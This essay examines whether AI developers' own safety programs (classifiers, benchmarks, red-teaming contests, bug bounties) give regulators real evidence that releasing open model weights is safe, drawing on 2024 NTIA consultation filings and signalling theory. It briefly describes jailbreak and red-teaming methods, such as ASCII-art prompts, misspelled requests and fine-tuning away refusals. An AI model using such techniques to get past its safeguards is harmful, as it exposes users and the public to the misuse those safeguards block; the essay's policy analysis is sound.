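# Developers' own safety programs as evidence in open-weight AI policy

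## Open weights, the 2024 consultation and the programs developers cite

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google, the French company Mistral AI and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI had released such models by early 2024, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two in August 2025. Other developers keep their weights private and offer access through a website or a programming interface.

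Since 2023, governments have been weighing whether to restrict the open release of model weights. Companies that favour open release often cite safety work they fund themselves, such as free filtering software, safety tests, contests in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and cash rewards for finding flaws. Here, "sponsored scrutiny program" means any tool, benchmark, event, challenge, bounty or grant that a developer pays for or supplies so that others can test or protect its models. People disagree about what regulators can learn from such a program when anyone can alter the model.

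### What release changes

A language model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine what output the model produces from an input such as a typed question. Training sets their values by running the model through many examples. A company that keeps its weights private handles every request on machines it controls, so it can refuse a request, log it, or close the account that sent it. The company loses most of that control once it publishes the weights.

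Once a model's weights are released, anyone can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that this typically takes far less knowledge and computing power than training a model from scratch. People can use fine-tuning to teach a model a language its developer neglected, or to stop it refusing dangerous requests and then share the altered copy. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that similar problems arise there. But a company selling that service can screen its customers' training data, while nobody screens what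 people do with a downloaded model.

The developer also can't see how people use the model on their own hardware. This privacy appeals to hospitals and banks that must keep their data confidential, but it also hides misuse. Kapoor and colleagues saw one partial exception. Companies that specialise in hosting models for others know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

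The developer also cannot take the model back. A distribution site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy of the weights, but people who already have the file can go on sharing it. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA described as built specifically to evade control by any one party. This matters for safety testing because a flaw found in open weights cannot be fixed for everyone, as it can in a closed service. The developer can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation.

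### Marginal risk

None of this shows that a given release is dangerous, since people already have other ways to do much of what a model does. The concept of marginal risk therefore covers only the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because someone could fine-tune a model on a particular victim and pass it to people with no skill, who could run it on a laptop. They reached this judgment even though people could make such images with Photoshop long before open image models existed. The researchers rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers and defenders both already had tools for the job. That second judgment applies to the models of early 2024, and they made it conditional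 on better models not upsetting the balance between attack and defence.

NTIA adopted the idea and added a comparison with open models already in circulation. Under this test, a new release adds risk only to the extent that it goes beyond the weights people can already download. OpenAI applied a version of the test to its own 2025 release. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it concluded that the larger model would not "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities" among open models. Each release, however, becomes part of the baseline for the next. NTIA recognized a similar problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

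### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights or into the system around it. At the model level, for example, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of its open models' training text and trained the models to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards include input and output filters, monitoring for abuse, and limits on who may have an account.

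A company running a closed service supplies protections both in the model and in the system around it. With open weights, only the model-level protections come with the weights, and whoever runs the model decides whether to add the rest. OpenAI called its document a model card rather than a system card because other people would be building the systems. It told businesses that they might need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. It also wrote that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past the refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections after release.

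When the US government took up the subject, it was unclear how well the trained-in protection works against such an attacker. NTIA reported "limited technical understanding of the relative efficacy of different safeguards", and thought that the protections available to closed models might add a good deal.

### The consultation of 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public and report back on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model meets the definition even if its developer has fitted safeguards against the dangerous uses, so the consultation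 started from what a model could be made to do rather than how it behaves by default.

NTIA issued its request for comment in February 2024, under the title *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, and gave the public thirty days. The request contained nine numbered groups of questions. Many concerned competition, licences or foreign policy. The fifth group was the one that invited developers to talk about their safety work:

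- "What model evaluations, if any, can help determine the risks or benefits" of making weights widely available?
- "Are there effective ways to create safeguards around foundation models", including in cases where the weights are already public?
- "Are there means by which to test or verify model weights?"

NTIA also asked which components of a model outsiders need to red-team it (deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses). It asked how open weights might make AI safer and whether companies had sound procedures for deciding how widely to release a model.

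The request gave developers with safety programs ample opportunity to describe them. NTIA welcomed "specific actionable proposals, rationales, and relevant facts", but it set no standard of proof and let commenters choose which questions to answer. By early April NTIA (2024) had received 332 written comments, several of them from companies that release weights. It drew heavily on the comments in its July report, which recommended monitoring the risks and did not call for immediate restrictions.

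### Four kinds of program

Developers have cited four kinds of program in that consultation and since. The programs differ in what they produce, who pays for them, who does the testing and who publishes the results.

**Free classifiers.** A safety classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or outputs as harmful so that an application can block them. Meta announced its classifier, Llama Guard, in *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, a few months before the consultation opened. Meta paid for it, trained it on a mix of public datasets, and published both the model and a paper on its methods and results. The company recommends that anyone building on its language models filter all inputs and outputs, and it gives away Llama Guard to help them do so. OpenAI has since released a free classifier too, and its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*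 describes tests in which the model sorted text according to several written policies supplied at the time of use.

**Developer-written benchmarks.** A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare how safely different models behave. Purple Llama also included one, which Meta believed to be the "first industry-wide set of cyber security safety evaluations" for language models. It measures how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it will help someone write malicious code or carry out an attack. Meta built the tests with its own security experts and decided what to ask and what counts as a good answer. It published the tests under a permissive licence, so anyone may run them on Meta's models or a competitor's and publish the scores.

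**Public events and prize challenges.** In August 2023 the hacking conference DEF CON hosted a contest to test models from eight developers, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives the number of participants as 2,244. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, by the White House official Mislove (2023), records that the companies supplied the models. Three outside groups organised the event. People from two of them, Humane Intelligence and AI Village, helped write the report on the contest's 2,702 submissions, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

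Two years later, OpenAI instead invited outsiders to test its model. On the day it released its open weights, it announced a red-teaming challenge on the smaller of the two models, with a prize fund of $500,000, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI launches red teaming*. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and drew over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). OpenAI funded the contest, but entrants could publish their own findings. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner, one of the prize-winners, describes presenting that work at a closing symposium, which took place long after the weights became public.

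**Bounties and grants.** A bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report, while a grant pays them in advance to look for flaws. In August 2024, 495 hackers took part in a bounty on OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a panel staffed by OLMo's own safety program judged the reports and awarded cash to participants who showed that the model's public documentation needed more information about its purpose, abilities or hazards.

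Meta's bounty program is much larger, but language models are only a small part of it. The company paid more than $2.3 million in 2024 for nearly 600 valid reports across all its products, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). For language models, it invites reports of privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract the training data. Under the program's rules, payment is at Meta's discretion, and the company may publish what it receives. The program does not appear to cover cases where a researcher gets the model to give dangerous advice.

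In all four kinds, the developer supplies something essential, whether money, the tool or the model, but its control over the result varies widely. Meta wrote the questions in its cybersecurity benchmark, while at DEF CON the companies supplied the models and outside groups organised the contest.

### Safety-washing and assurance

Critics call safety work that is mostly for show "safety-washing." The essay *Beware safety-washing* defines the term as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when that isn't true. Its examples include choosing whichever idea of safety suits the company, and featuring a safety team in publicity without giving the team much power.

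The word is modelled on "greenwashing", and technology policy already had a similar term, "ethics-washing". Wagner (2018) used it in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, crediting it to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner objected that companies and governments treated ethics as "an easy alternative to government regulation", and proposed independent outside oversight as one remedy. By the time Bietti (2020) published *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the term was common enough to have provoked a backlash against talk of ethics altogether.

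Adam Scholl carried the idea over to AI safety in July 2022. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the word as a handle for people who misleadingly present their projects as helpful to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One reader replied that the term had been in use among AI ethics people in 2018, so the post probably popularised it rather than coined it. Scholl also made a concession that critics sometimes forget: greenwashing often does some good. The hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels probably saves a little water, and some of the people who put it up sincerely care. By the same reasoning, showing that a safety program has some benefit, or that its staff mean well, does not dispose of the charge. In the sense that matters for open-weight policy, safety-washing means presenting work as a gain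 in safety when it does little for safety and mainly serves reputation or lobbying. (Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, about benchmarks that claim to measure safety and in fact track a model's general ability.)

A regulator would rather have assurance. NTIA was working on this idea before the consultation on weights began. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) described assurance as providing "reliable evidence to external stakeholders" that an AI system is safe, legal and otherwise trustworthy. Its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) refers to "justified confidence" that a system "operates in context in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed". The words "in context" are hard to apply to open weights, because the developer does not know the contexts in which people will run them.

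Official definitions of assurance allow developers to provide it themselves. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts developers among those who can carry it out, but gives third parties a particularly important role, partly because the public cares as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. NTIA likewise reserved the word "audit" for independent evaluations. The stricter sense of assurance is the useful one for judging developers' claims. In that sense, assurance is evidence that an outsider, such as a regulator, can rely on without having to trust the developer.

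A developer's safety program can fail to assure a regulator without being safety-washing. A classifier may catch most of what it should, or a contest may reveal unknown flaws, and the regulator may still learn little about whether a particular set of weights was safe to publish. The question is which of these programs, if any, give a regulator evidence it can rely on when anyone can alter the weights and nobody can recall them, and which mainly help the developer make its case.

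## What developers told the US government in 2024

Meta sent NTIA a 48-page filing. The company had published the weights of Llama 2, then its main language model, in July 2023, and it had more to lose from restrictions than most other commenters. Much of the filing concerns the economy, national security and the risk that other countries will take the lead if the United States holds its own companies back. Meta's safety programs fill only a few pages, but they support the claim that a company can publish weights responsibly, and the rest of the filing depends on that claim.

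### Meta's programs and the claims they support

Meta cited Llama Guard, its free classifier, to NTIA as evidence that developers who build on its models have a way to protect their users. Tools like it, Meta wrote, "when combined with our models, increase safety at the system level". Llama Guard protects an application's users only if the developer has switched it on. Meta gave NTIA no figures on how many developers do so, or on how much harmful text the classifier catches.

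Elsewhere in the filing, Meta was less confident about this kind of tool. On privacy, it granted that closed models have an advantage because the company running them can classify prompts and spot attempts to extract personal information. But it added that such techniques "have yet to be made resilient to repeated attacks or jailbreaks". (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) Llama Guard also classifies prompts, so the same objection applies to it. A company running a closed model can at least make sure the filter is on.

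Meta also wrote, twice, that more work was needed on benchmarks for judging the quality of existing safeguards, both open and closed. It was probably right, which means that in March 2024 it had no agreed way to show NTIA how good Llama Guard was.

Meta used outsiders' findings to support a different claim, that open release makes models safer over time. Meta said that since publishing Llama 2 it had tracked dozens of bug reports, feature requests and improvements from developers, which led to changes in its next models and better tools in the Purple Llama project. It gave more detail about BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot. Researchers testing BlenderBot 2 found ways to trick it into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to these tricks. This is decent evidence for the claim, though Meta described no fix for BlenderBot 2 itself.

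The other example is weaker. Meta cited ArtPrompt, a February 2024 paper by Fengqing Jiang and colleagues about jailbreaks that use ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). Meta itself said the researchers found vulnerabilities in closed models as well as open ones, so outsiders evidently did not need the weights to find this sort of flaw. Meta had also not yet done much with the result, writing that it was "taking note" of the paper for future work on benchmarks.

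Meta described its red-teaming of Llama 2 as evidence that it tests models before release. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, with expertise in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They tried to get the model to help with criminal planning, human trafficking and other harms, using methods such as misspelling requests or spreading them over a long conversation. Meta separately tested whether the model could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta left the results out of its filing and cited the Llama 2 research paper for them in a footnote.

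In the same passage, Meta mentioned the August 2023 DEF CON event, where by its own, rather generous count over 2,500 hackers tested models from several companies. Meta had released Llama 2 the month before, so the findings could help with later models but could not have informed the decision to release Llama 2.

Meta believed CyberSecEval, the cybersecurity benchmark in Purple Llama, was the most extensive of its kind. It said it used the benchmark to understand and reduce the cyber risks of Code Llama-Instruct, a model that writes code, before releasing it. Meta wrote that, as a result, "good-faith actors" had one of the safest coding assistants available. It gave no scores for Code Llama-Instruct or any competitor.

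### What Meta conceded

In its answers to NTIA's questions about released weights, Meta acknowledged that safety problems can be harder to fix in open models because the developer "can't issue patches", as it could for ordinary software. In defense of open models, it pointed out that a bad actor who finds a flaw in a closed model is unlikely to report it, which leaves the owner to find it alone. That is true, but Meta was comparing malicious users of closed models with helpful users of open ones. A bad actor who finds a flaw in an open model is no more likely to report it.

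Meta also accepted that a skilled, well-funded developer with both a model's code and its weights may be able to remove the guardrails. It still favoured publishing both, arguing that well-meaning developers benefit much less from weights alone and that fixes to code spread faster than fixes to weights.

Asked whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public, Meta said it knew of no technique that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could not overcome. It said it therefore concentrates on assessing and reducing risks before release. After release, it relies on the open-source community to find problems and uses the findings to improve its next models and the Purple Llama tools.

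This is a sensible policy, but it changes how much each program can count as evidence. If nobody can take the weights back, a regulator mainly needs to know what the developer learned before publishing them. Most of what Meta cited comes later or works outside the model. Llama Guard runs in other people's applications, bug reports improve the next version, and the hackers at DEF CON tested a model that was already public. The in-house red-teaming and CyberSecEval came before release, but they are also the programs Meta controlled most and for which it reported the fewest results to NTIA.

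NTIA also asked which parts of a model testers need. Meta replied that a large group of testers imitating ordinary users should have a simple interface, so that they don't waste time learning to handle weights. It said testers imitating a hostile state should have the weights, because such an opponent is likely to obtain them. By that reasoning, a contest in which thousands of people message a chatbot reveals little about what a hostile intelligence service could do with the model.

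Meta cited testers' need for weights as a reason for open release, and called responsible open release the best way to test or verify a model's weights. But a developer can give testers the weights without releasing them to everyone. Meta had given the first Llama model to researchers before it moved to a permissive licence.

### What Meta asked for

Meta's first recommendation was that the government minimise "restrictive limitations on open source AI". The company wanted policy to focus on the responsible development of all models, whether or not their weights are public. It asked for more funding for the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was open to federal legislation, provided it concerned common standards, but warned against a rush to "hard law".

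Meta urged NTIA to work with NIST on standard evaluations and on thresholds for the results. It said this work would give companies crucial guidance, including on "how and whether we decide to release certain models", but it did not promise to hold back a model that failed. Meta thought it "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks" before there was a consensus. It said the measures might be unreliable and would soon be out of date, and that nobody would be able to compare models if different authorities imposed different measures.

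Meta cited its own benchmark as a reason for confidence while opposing any benchmark the government might require. These positions can be consistent. Developers can learn from an imperfect test, and standards bodies usually start from methods already tried, so NIST would have had less to work with if Meta had waited for it before building CyberSecEval. A bad compulsory benchmark could do harm, because companies would train their models to pass it and officials might mistake a pass for safety.

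Microsoft (2024) also described how voluntary work can come before regulation. It recommended voluntary frameworks as a stopgap while international standards, which are slow to write, were being developed. It cited the example of cybersecurity, where organisations of all sizes, including open-source projects, had adopted common ways of handling reported flaws, mostly by choice.

Meta told NTIA that the field had no agreed way of measuring certain risks, but also that Code Llama-Instruct was one of the safest tools of its type. If the first statement is right, it is hard to see how Meta could know the second, which compares its model with other companies' models. Meta could have avoided this conflict by claiming less, for example by reporting only the test it ran, the scores it got, and the dangers it left unmeasured.

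Meta treated the lack of standards as a reason for the government not to require tests yet, but not as a reason to wait before publishing models like Llama 2. However, Meta told NTIA that it had restricted Audiobox, which generates speech and other sound, to a small group of researchers because people might use it to impersonate others. It had also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It suggested that some highly advanced models should perhaps go to researchers first.

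### Who cited what

Like Meta, Google had released open weights. It published a toolkit for developers with its Gemma models in February 2024, and Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) described the toolkit and the tests it had run on the models. A month later, Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) presented the same programs to NTIA. Other comments came from GitHub (2024), the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns; Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models; and OpenAI (2024), which kept its main models closed at the time.

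| Filing | Own safety work cited | Outside work cited |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard, CyberSecEval, red-teaming of Llama 2 | Research on marginal risk, the DEF CON event, guidance from the Partnership on AI |
| Google | Developer toolkit, a method for building classifiers, red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests of Gemma | Research on misuse, staged access and ways of improving models after training |
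| Microsoft | An internal Responsible AI Standard and impact assessment, but no classifier or benchmark of its own | WMDP (a public test for harmful capabilities), NIST's risk framework, guidance from the Partnership on AI |
| GitHub | Rules on what users may host, but no safety tool for models | Research on marginal risk, evaluation and AI systems |
| Hugging Face | Bias tests for image generators, controls on access to hosted models | A large body of academic work on auditing and on flaws in evaluation |
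| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, a study of GPT-4 and biological threats, cybersecurity grants | Very little |

The companies that cited the most safety work of their own had a flagship model to defend, whether open or closed. GitHub and Hugging Face had no such model and relied on other people's research. NTIA therefore heard about each safety program mainly from the company that ran it.

IBM and Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator, also commented. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises both filings as general arguments for openness. IBM wanted the government to protect open innovation, saying it increases safety and competitiveness, and Stability AI said open models promote transparency, security and privacy. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, went further, saying developers should be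 free to publish weights even for the most advanced models.

Some of the outside support that companies cited came from groups they were involved in. To show that others took Llama Guard seriously, Meta wrote that MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, was standardising similar safeguards. Meta belonged to the consortium's AI safety working group. Meta also recommended the release guidance of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and campaigners, calling it one of the most comprehensive frameworks available. In support, it quoted Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president who was also vice-chair of the partnership's board.

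It makes sense for the people who build the technology to help write its technical standards, but an official reading the comments could easily have counted the same companies twice. The AI Alliance, which Meta had founded with IBM, sent NTIA its own comment. According to the Open Source Initiative, that comment asked for regulation based on independent research. Microsoft was more careful than most to disclose its ties, stating in footnotes that it sponsored the Partnership on AI and the Open Source Initiative and that it was a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it recommended.

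### Accidents and attacks

GitHub divided the risks of AI into reckless use, in which someone trusts a system they shouldn't, and malicious use, in which someone intends harm. This distinction helps in judging all these programs. GitHub thought open weights added no risk of reckless use and might reduce it, since people building an application can learn more about an open model. It accepted that open weights add some risk of malicious use, because malicious users can run a model without the filters and monitoring that closed services often have.

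Meta's tools deal well enough with recklessness. A small company building a homework helper on Llama 2 has good reason to install Llama Guard, and might install nothing if there were no free classifier. Programmers can use CyberSecEval to check whether a model tends to suggest insecure code. This is the best argument for such programs, and a good one, because accidents and careless products hurt people too. But the consultation was about "dual-use" models, and someone who intends to do serious harm with one will not install the filter.

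Much of the case for release rested on marginal risk and did not depend on developers' safety programs. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk, and Meta and GitHub cited the research on it by Kapoor and colleagues. Meta's example was phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. Criminals could write such emails long before language models existed, and they cause harm only if the recipient is deceived.

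If that reasoning holds for a given model, its developer can justify releasing the weights without any classifier. If the model would give a criminal new powers, adding a classifier doesn't justify the release, because the criminal can delete it. A classifier helps mostly with accidents. Meta used both the argument about new powers and the argument about classifiers in one filing, without saying which one it mainly relied on.

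Microsoft and GitHub both replied that safety depends on more than the model. Microsoft wrote that model-level protections are "necessary but not sufficient" and that developers must add further safeguards when they build applications. It quoted Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model. GitHub wanted evaluators to test whole systems and warned against focusing too narrowly on the risk that people will fine-tune safeguards away. This is good advice for most products but less helpful for published weights, because whoever downloads them chooses the system. Microsoft also noted in its table of risks that the developer can neither monitor nor prevent misuse of published weights.

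GitHub said few people knew enough about machine learning to modify a model for harmful ends, so the number of likely attackers was small for the time being, but it did not say this would last. Microsoft said some capabilities might be too dangerous to leave to voluntary measures. It suggested that the government might require a licence for a model that could help someone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or restrict the model's export.

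### Google's different conclusion

Google wrote that its Gemma models included "state-of-the-art safety features and tools", among them a method for building a classifier from very few examples. But it was franker than Meta about the toolkit's limitations, and acknowledged that protections against unintended behaviour in open models are vulnerable to hostile fine-tuning. It also explained that classifiers work better on a closed service because the company can apply them in one place. Open models end up on many platforms and devices, where Google said similar protections are "more difficult to coordinate and achieve at scale".

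The more useful part of the filing describes Google's dangerous-capability evaluations. Google fine-tuned a base model to make it as prone as possible to the undesirable behaviour, then measured how close the result came to a dangerous ability. Google called this an "upper bound", meaning an estimate of the worst the model could do if somebody tried to misuse it. The tests covered cybersecurity, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They produced no results of concern for Gemma.

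A regulator would find Google's fine-tuning test more relevant to open weights than a test of whether the original model refuses harmful requests, because an attacker might also fine-tune the model. The test's value depends on how hard Google's fine-tuners tried, but the filing does not describe their methods or give scores.

Google also treated uncertainty as a reason not to release weights. It said it had held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models because evaluation methods were immature and nobody could recall published weights. It expected that some future models would call for a presumption against publishing their weights. One possible rule was that a developer should first offer its most capable models through a controlled service "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents". Meta had concluded from the same gap in the science mainly that the government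 should wait.

The two companies' positions on regulation were closer than this suggests. In a footnote, Google advised the Commerce Department to be cautious about restricting releases until there were more precise definitions. It also wanted whoever was closest to the end user, usually not Google itself, to bear most of the legal responsibility for misuse.

Each company's view of the risks suited its business. Google's most capable models were closed, so a presumption against opening such models would have affected it little while hindering rivals like Meta. According to the Open Source Initiative, the venture capital firm a16z gave NTIA a general warning to be wary of claims about open models from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". The warning is fair, though a16z had its own interests, and it applies equally to reassurance from companies that want to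 keep publishing weights.

### The doubters

OpenAI addressed system-level safeguards most directly, telling NTIA that developers of open models may be unable to rely on them because a malicious user who has the weights can often remove them. It concluded that a rigorous assessment should test the model with the changes an attacker could realistically make, including fine-tuning. OpenAI said it already did some testing of this kind, for example in its work on biological risks.

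OpenAI gave an example of what a developer loses by publishing weights. It had recently worked with Microsoft to detect and shut out several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If those weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI would not have detected them.

OpenAI was selling access to closed models, so it had a reason to stress the difference in safeguards between open and closed models. Like Meta, it relied on its own programs. It cited its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules by which it rates the dangers of its models, and its own study, which found that GPT-4 posed no significant marginal risk of helping someone create a biological threat. But OpenAI thought the difference in safeguards had had "limited consequences" so far, because even its own best models were not especially risky. It wanted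 developers to assess catastrophic risks in models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, and would have exempted cheaper ones. If a future model proved very dangerous, OpenAI expected that reducing the risk of open release might depend on preparing the outside world, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Hugging Face, a strong supporter of open weights, warned that developer-run evaluations "may underplay limitations and harms of a model", often unintentionally. Developers can choose flattering measures, test a model on questions that were already in its training data, or report results for a different version from the one they sell. Hugging Face also criticized the available safeguards, saying that training a model to behave well makes misuse somewhat harder but has limited robustness. Automatic filters on prompts and outputs have the familiar faults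 of content moderation and may treat some groups of people unfairly.

Hugging Face thought that open weights were part of the remedy, since they let outsiders run their own tests, including some that are impossible through a company's interface. Its argument therefore favours release but weakens the evidence that developers offer for it. Hugging Face also recommended that companies reporting to the government disclose which replicable evaluations they had run, rather than their red-teaming results. By that standard, CyberSecEval is the best of the programs Meta cited, because anyone can rerun it, while nobody can repeat the work of 350 red-teamers from a description of who they were.

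GitHub similarly complained that developers had published some of their tests, but not the ones behind the claim that open models might need restricting. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. The same secrecy makes it hard to accept developers' reassurances. Google reported that its weapons-related tests had found nothing alarming in Gemma, but its filing gave NTIA no way to check this.

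A few commenters from outside the industry were more sceptical of open release. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Withers (2024), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, examined the comparison with open-source software, on which Meta relied heavily. Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* found that open-weight models have some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways. Meta had described one such difference when it told NTIA that it could not patch a released model.

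When OpenAI published open weights in 2025, its model card repeated much of the warning it had given NTIA. It also announced a red-teaming challenge that day, a sponsored program of the kind Meta had described in its filing.

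## When a developer's program is evidence that a release is safe

OpenAI's challenge began after the weights were public, so nothing the entrants found could have stopped the release. Other programs start before release. Companies use both kinds to make much the same argument, that the weights are safe to publish because they run the program.

### The missing steps

A regulator who accepts that argument has to believe five things:

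1. The company runs the program.
2. The program measures something that bears on how dangerous the model is.
3. The model did well.
4. The result still holds after other people get the weights and change them.
5. Any remaining danger is small enough to justify publishing.

It is usually easy to check that a program exists, and Meta's filing to NTIA dealt mostly with that. The other steps in arguing that a release is safe need separate evidence. Releasing a classifier with a language model, for instance, does not measure anything about the model. A company may run a demanding test but not publish the score, or publish a good score that holds only while the model's safeguards are intact. How much danger is acceptable is also partly a political judgement, so tests alone cannot settle it.

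A program can be weak evidence that a release is safe even if some of these steps are doubtful, and we can use probability theory to work out how weak.

### How far evidence should move belief

Call a release safe if the risk it adds is acceptable, and suppose a regulator learns some fact E about it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid E)}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{safe})}{P(E\mid\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

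The fraction on the far right is the odds that the release is safe before the regulator learns E, and the fraction on the left is the odds afterwards. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of E if the release is safe divided by its probability if the release is unsafe. E raises the regulator's confidence that the release is safe only to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth, because it leaves every belief unchanged.

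In an invented example, a regulator starts out 80% confident that a release is safe (odds of 4 to 1) and then learns that the developer runs a safety program. If 95% of developers with safe releases run one, but so do 90% of developers with unsafe releases, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. The regulator's confidence should rise from 80% to about 81%.

Suppose the developer instead reports that its model passed a test that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe models pass 30% of the time. A safe model is three times as likely to pass, so the odds that the model is safe rise from 4:1 to 12:1, and confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

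That pass is weaker evidence if the developer ran three such tests, all independent, and would have reported a pass on any of them. The probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999, for a safe model and 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, for an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5, and confidence that the model is safe should rise only to 0.86. A regulator who doesn't know about the other two tests will mistakenly raise it to 0.92.

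The full record might be much worse. If the model passed one test and failed two, the regulator's confidence should drop to about 0.20. A safe model would produce that record less than 3% of the time, while an unsafe one would produce it 44% of the time. The developer can therefore badly mislead the regulator without publishing anything false.

If the three tests were near copies of each other rather than independent, a model would tend to pass or fail them all. A developer would then gain little by picking the best result, but three passes would be hardly stronger evidence than one.

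A real regulator would not know these probabilities. The most important one is how often unsafe models pass. If unsafe models passed 80% of the time instead of 30%, a single pass would raise confidence only to 0.82. Developers could estimate this rate by running the test on models they know to be dangerous, such as copies their staff have trained to misbehave.

If running a safety program made releases much safer, programs would be more common among safe releases than unsafe ones, and having a program would be better evidence that a release is safe. But someone would have to show that programs have this effect.

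### Costly signals, cheap talk and silence

A company might reply that its programs are expensive, and that it wouldn't spend the money if it didn't take safety seriously. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such spending is informative. In Spence's example, employers can see how much education applicants have, but not how productive they are. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

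Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That much education costs the more productive workers 0.75 and the others 1.5, so only the more productive workers study to earn the extra 1. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart, even though in this example it makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

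A signal is informative if developers with something to hide have more to lose by sending it. OpenAI's prize fund would have cost the company the same whether its model was safe or dangerous. Letting entrants publish what they find is more informative, because a developer that knows of a serious flaw has more to fear from publication. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for a related test of how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for.

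CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the theory of costly signals to AI. The kinds of signal it distinguishes include sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, and public commitments that tie the sender's hands. A prize fund is a sunk cost. A public promise to withhold any model that fails a certain test ties the developer's hands, and it costs little unless the model fails, as Spence's theory requires. In experiments on signals between states, Quek (*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, 2020) found that both kinds could add credibility only when the costs were high.

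Even a good signal is harder for a regulator to interpret than for an employer. In Spence's account of the job market, employers hire many people, see how they turn out and correct their beliefs. A regulator sees few releases of powerful models, and neither it nor the developer can observe most of what people do with them. Large developers, however, can build a reputation because they return with every new model, whereas Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to do so. This gives developers some reason not to mislead officials, though a false reassurance will hurt them only if someone finds out.

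Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something a receiver does not, where the receiver's decision affects them both. They showed that the sender will report only a broad range within which the truth lies, and that the receiver can learn more when their interests are closer. When a developer says its model is safe, a regulator can similarly infer, at most, that the danger is below the level at which the company would have withheld the model.

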